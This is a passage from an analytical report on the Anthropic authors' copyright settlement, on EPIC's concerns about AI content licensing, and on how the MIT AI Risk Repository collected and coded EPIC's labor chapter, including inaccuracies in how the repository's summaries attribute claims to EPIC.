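A book was eligible only if it had a standard identification number and Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate collections, LibGen or PiLiMi. It also had to be registered with the Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. Some authors missed out because their publishers had not registered their books. Companies have rarely volunteered to pay in these disputes, but one publisher, Macmillan, offered to make up the money its authors lost this way.

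The settlement compensated authors, but not for EPIC's main complaint, the use of people's work without their consent. Anthropic paid for downloading pirated copies, and under Alsup's ruling, a company that obtained the same books legally could train on them without paying the authors anything more. The payment is also a fixed sum per work, so authors will not receive more if Claude becomes more profitable.

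Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, overstated the reach of Alsup's ruling on training when she said in July that it "remains the law today". The Authors Guild, which strongly disagrees with the ruling, notes that it does not bind courts in other cases. Alsup had also certified the class only for the piracy claims, so his finding on training applies only to the three named plaintiffs.

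Those authors gave up only past claims, and none about what AI systems produce, according to the settlement notice, *Bartz et al v Anthropic PBC notice*. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing Anthropic separately. Others objected that the sum was too small, but Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. She also cut the lawyers' fees to about $101 million from the $187.5 million they requested.

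### Licensing and the 2024 sequel

In 2023 EPIC recommended licensing, in which an AI company pays for material before using it. By May 2024 the Associated Press, the image library Shutterstock and the discussion site Reddit had made such deals. But in the report's sequel, EPIC warned that these deals could undermine the protection they were meant to provide.

EPIC worried that licensing could hurt competition. If a news organization licenses its archive exclusively to OpenAI, smaller developers must do without it or risk a lawsuit. EPIC also thought that AI companies might use licenses to end or prevent lawsuits before a court could rule on whether training on copyrighted work is legal. It noted that OpenAI was negotiating with news organizations, including some that were suing it for copyright infringement.

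The Anthropic case supports part of that second concern, although it ended in a settlement, not a license. Alsup had already ruled on training, but because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed his ruling. Thomson Reuters and Ross, by contrast, litigated their case to an appellate decision.

EPIC's third worry, and the most important for labor, is that the owner of content is often not the person who made it. Google agreed to pay $60 million to license what Reddit's users had written, but the users got nothing because Reddit's terms of service give the site broad rights to their posts. Even artists who avoid such sites can lose control of their work if somebody else posts it there. Book authors are better placed because their publishing contracts usually entitle them to a share, and the Anthropic settlement followed that practice.

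EPIC's remedies in the sequel are firmer than those in the labor chapter. It wants to ban exclusive licenses for AI training, and to stop platforms from licensing users' posts unless they get clear consent, share the profits, or both. It would also require AI companies to get artists' consent before letting a model imitate their style. Until such rules exist, it suggests that artists use Glaze and Nightshade, software that disrupts training on their images. By the time the sequel was published, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, had opened an inquiry into Reddit's licensing deals.

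Paying creators could still conflict with EPIC's aim of reducing the power of large companies, and EPIC doesn't resolve this conflict. Banning exclusive deals would let a small developer license the same archive as OpenAI, but the developer would still need to be able to afford it. A general duty to pay for training data might therefore help creators while leaving fewer companies able to build models.

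The rule EPIC sought on users' posts could make profit sharing a legal requirement rather than a request, but only for people who post online. EPIC proposed nothing similar for employees or data workers. Its press release, *Generative AI Potential Benefits are Overshadowed by Actual Harms* (2024), lists the sequel's four new subjects as elections, privacy, data degradation and content licensing.

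## How does the MIT AI Risk Repository classify the chapter?

In August 2024, researchers at MIT and several other institutions released the AI Risk Repository, a public database that collects AI risks from existing papers and reports and sorts them under common headings. EPIC's report was one of its first 43 sources, and the repository uses the title of the labor chapter as the name of a risk. Its description of that risk comes from a single paragraph about the market power of large technology companies.

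### Building the repository

Many researchers had published lists of AI risks, but they had worked separately and often used the same word for different things. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) give the example of "privacy", which covers different harms in different lists. They wanted to bring the lists together so that researchers, companies and governments could compare them.

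In April 2024 the repository's researchers searched Scopus, an index of academic literature, and seven archives of unpublished papers. A document qualified if it proposed its own structured classification of AI risks and was not limited to one industry, one place or one kind of risk. The searches and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the documents most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945 because the software was no longer finding relevant ones. They then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43.

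The database search found 21 of those 43, citations in other documents led to 13, and experts suggested nine. EPIC's report, number 31 on the list, probably came from a citation or an expert, because academic indexes seldom cover advocacy groups' reports and Google Scholar did not list this one.

Reviewers next copied each document's risks into a spreadsheet, with page numbers. They kept the original wording to avoid interpreting it. For the labor chapter, the reviewer used EPIC's heading as the name of the risk, although the chapter's list of harms has two entries with other names.

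Finally, Slattery and colleagues coded the risks under two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy covers who or what causes a risk (a human, an AI system or other), whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after a company deploys the AI system. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For each taxonomy, they started with a published classification, tested it on a sample of risks and revised the categories that did not work, repeating the process until the categories were stable.

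The repository grew from about 770 risks at its release in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The project's main page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the number of source documents as 74. Slattery and colleagues' detailed statistics describe an earlier version, from spring 2025, with 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

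### The record for the labor chapter

A third-party copy of the record, PromptRiskDB's *Labor Manipulation, Theft, and Displacement*, has these codes:

| Field | Code |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human |
| Intent | Intentional |
| Timing | Other |
| Subdomain | 6.2, Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |

Slattery and colleagues' published tables only weakly confirm this copy. They list EPIC's report under subdomain 6.2 and under every code for entity, intent and timing, because the report contains many different risks.

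Slattery and colleagues use "intentional" for any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which is broader than the everyday meaning. An employer who automates a department to save money expects to need fewer people, so the job losses count as intentional even if the employer regrets them. "Other" under timing means that the source gives no clear time or that the risk can occur both before and after deployment. That suits EPIC's paragraph, which covers both the hiring of researchers to develop AI and the effect of the finished tools on office work.

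The reviewer copied the description's five sentences word for word from pages 44 and 45 of EPIC's report, where Fergusson and colleagues argue that a few large companies control most AI jobs. Only the last sentence is about AI taking over work, and its only claim is that the tools are meant to raise productivity and automate tasks. The job cuts in the sentence before it are ordinary layoffs at technology companies when the economy weakens. The description therefore has very little about displacement, the chapter's best-covered subject, and nothing about manipulation, creators or data workers. It also omits EPIC's warning, two paragraphs earlier in the report, that it was too early to know how generative AI would affect labor markets.

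### One subdomain per risk

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks belong in more than one domain, and they assign each of these to the single most relevant subdomain. This prevents double counting, but at least two other subdomains overlap with the labor chapter. The percentages below are for the 65-document version.

| Subdomain | What it covers | Parts of the labor chapter that fit | Share of risks | Share of documents |
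|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or control it | Large companies' hold on AI jobs and computing power; profits that don't reach data workers | 4% | 41% |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | AI automates jobs, makes them worse or leaves workers open to exploitation | Job losses, lower pay, conditions at Sama | 3% | 41% |
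| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI reproduces human creative work, such as art, writing and code, and undermines the people who live by it | Unpaid use of artists' and writers' work; experienced programmers losing value | 2% | 35% |

The five sentences in the record fit 6.1 at least as well as 6.2. Slattery and colleagues' account of 6.1 cites EPIC among its sources and begins almost exactly as the labor record's description does, with the computing power, expertise, money and data that advanced AI requires. The timing code also fits 6.1 better, since 45% of the risks there have "other" as their timing, compared with 11% in 6.2. But 6.2 is defensible, because the name of the risk is about labor and most of the five sentences concern jobs in some way.

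Because of this classification, someone who filters the database for concentrated power will miss this record, and someone looking for evidence on job losses will get a paragraph largely about the structure of the technology industry.

Creators and data workers are missing from the description because of the excerpt the reviewer chose, not because of the one-subdomain rule. If the reviewer had copied EPIC's passage on page 49 about overseas workers and artists, the record would include both groups, and the rule would then have forced a choice between subdomains 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3. The repository also counts subcategories as separate risks, so other parts of the chapter may have their own entries.

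One reviewer extracted each risk, another coded it, and they discussed difficult cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for mistakes and personal bias. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 decisions in a trial of the document selection, but there is no similar figure for the codes because only one reviewer coded each risk. A second coder could reasonably have put the labor record in 6.1, or coded its intent as "other", the most common intent code in 6.2.

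Slattery and colleagues found risks from 11 of the 24 subdomains in EPIC's report as a whole, but none from the three on discrimination and toxicity. Yet Fergusson and colleagues write that discrimination is "at the heart of every risk outlined in this paper". They gave the subject a one-page "spotlight" instead of a chapter, which may be why it has no code. A missing code is therefore poor evidence that a source ignored a risk.

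### How common is subdomain 6.2?

Subdomain 6.2, which covers risks about inequality and employment, appears in 41% of documents but accounts for only 3% of risks. A document is included in the 41% if it contains even one such risk, while the 3% is the subdomain's share of all risks.

Slattery and colleagues could assign about 1,400 risks to a domain, and about 42 of these (3%) fall in the employment subdomain. They came from roughly 26 documents, or one or two per document on average, while the average document contributed about 22 risks of all kinds. Many authors thus include employment in their lists, but few divide it into several risks, as they often do with technical failures. The subdomain for AI systems that lack capability or robustness accounts for 9% of risks and appears in 56% of documents.

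The 3% would probably be higher if risks could have more than one subdomain, since some risks in 6.1 and 6.3 also concern work. Neither percentage measures how serious or likely job losses are. Dividing one risk into five gives it more weight in the database without making it more dangerous.

The 26 documents behind the 41% are also not all independent of one another. Three of the documents in 6.2 are successive papers by Weidinger and colleagues on closely related lists of risks, one of which was the starting point for the domain taxonomy. Of all 65 documents, 20 are narrative reviews of earlier literature, and 25 do not explain their methods in any detail.

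### What the MIT paper attributes to EPIC

Slattery and colleagues also wrote a summary of each subdomain, and these summaries draw on more of EPIC's report than the labor record does. Under 6.2, they cite EPIC for the claims that displacement could worsen inequality and that AI companies have exploited low-paid workers. Under 6.3, they cite it on the use of copyrighted works without permission and on the uncertain legal position of people whose work AI companies have used. Those two points come mainly from EPIC's intellectual property chapter. Together, the summaries cover the data workers and creators missing from the labor record.

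The summaries do not always match what EPIC wrote, though. Slattery and colleagues cite EPIC alone for the claim that the jobs left after widespread automation could be "more monotonous and less engaging" as AI takes over complex tasks. This claim is not in the labor chapter or any other chapter of the report. In the closest passage, on page 47, Fergusson and colleagues report the opposite view, held by supporters of generative AI, that it can take over repetitive tasks and leave people more time for complex or creative ones.

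EPIC does warn that AI could devalue labor and fundamentally change what some jobs require, and Slattery and colleagues may have interpreted that as a warning about monotony. They may also have attached the citation to the wrong sentence. The claim could still be true, but anyone who wants to use it needs a different source.

In a neighboring sentence, Slattery and colleagues write that generative AI companies have exploited "dispensable workers" such as refugees, prisoners and people on low incomes. This sentence is harder to judge because it cites three sources. EPIC's chapter supports the low-income example with the Sama case but contains nothing about refugees or prisoners, so those examples presumably come from the other two sources.

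### What inclusion means

The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the quotations and page numbers in the database as "supporting evidence", but they are evidence only that an author described a risk, not that the risk is real. Reviewers did not check the facts behind the risks they recorded, so EPIC's mistaken claim that 48% of companies had replaced workers with ChatGPT would not have kept the chapter out.

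Slattery and colleagues write that inclusion is not "an endorsement of a risk's framing or significance", and that the database does not show how likely a risk is or how much harm it would do. They discarded 87 entries, but only because these did not meet their definition of a risk, which is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. Both well-documented and speculative harms can meet that definition.

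The sources also differ greatly in how much evidence they contain. Of the nine documents the MIT AI Risk Initiative added in December 2025, one bases its classification on 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and another on 135 incidents involving chatbots. EPIC compiled its report from news coverage, research and legal argument within six months of ChatGPT's release. The repository gives all three sets of risks the same kinds of codes, none of which indicates the strength of the evidence.
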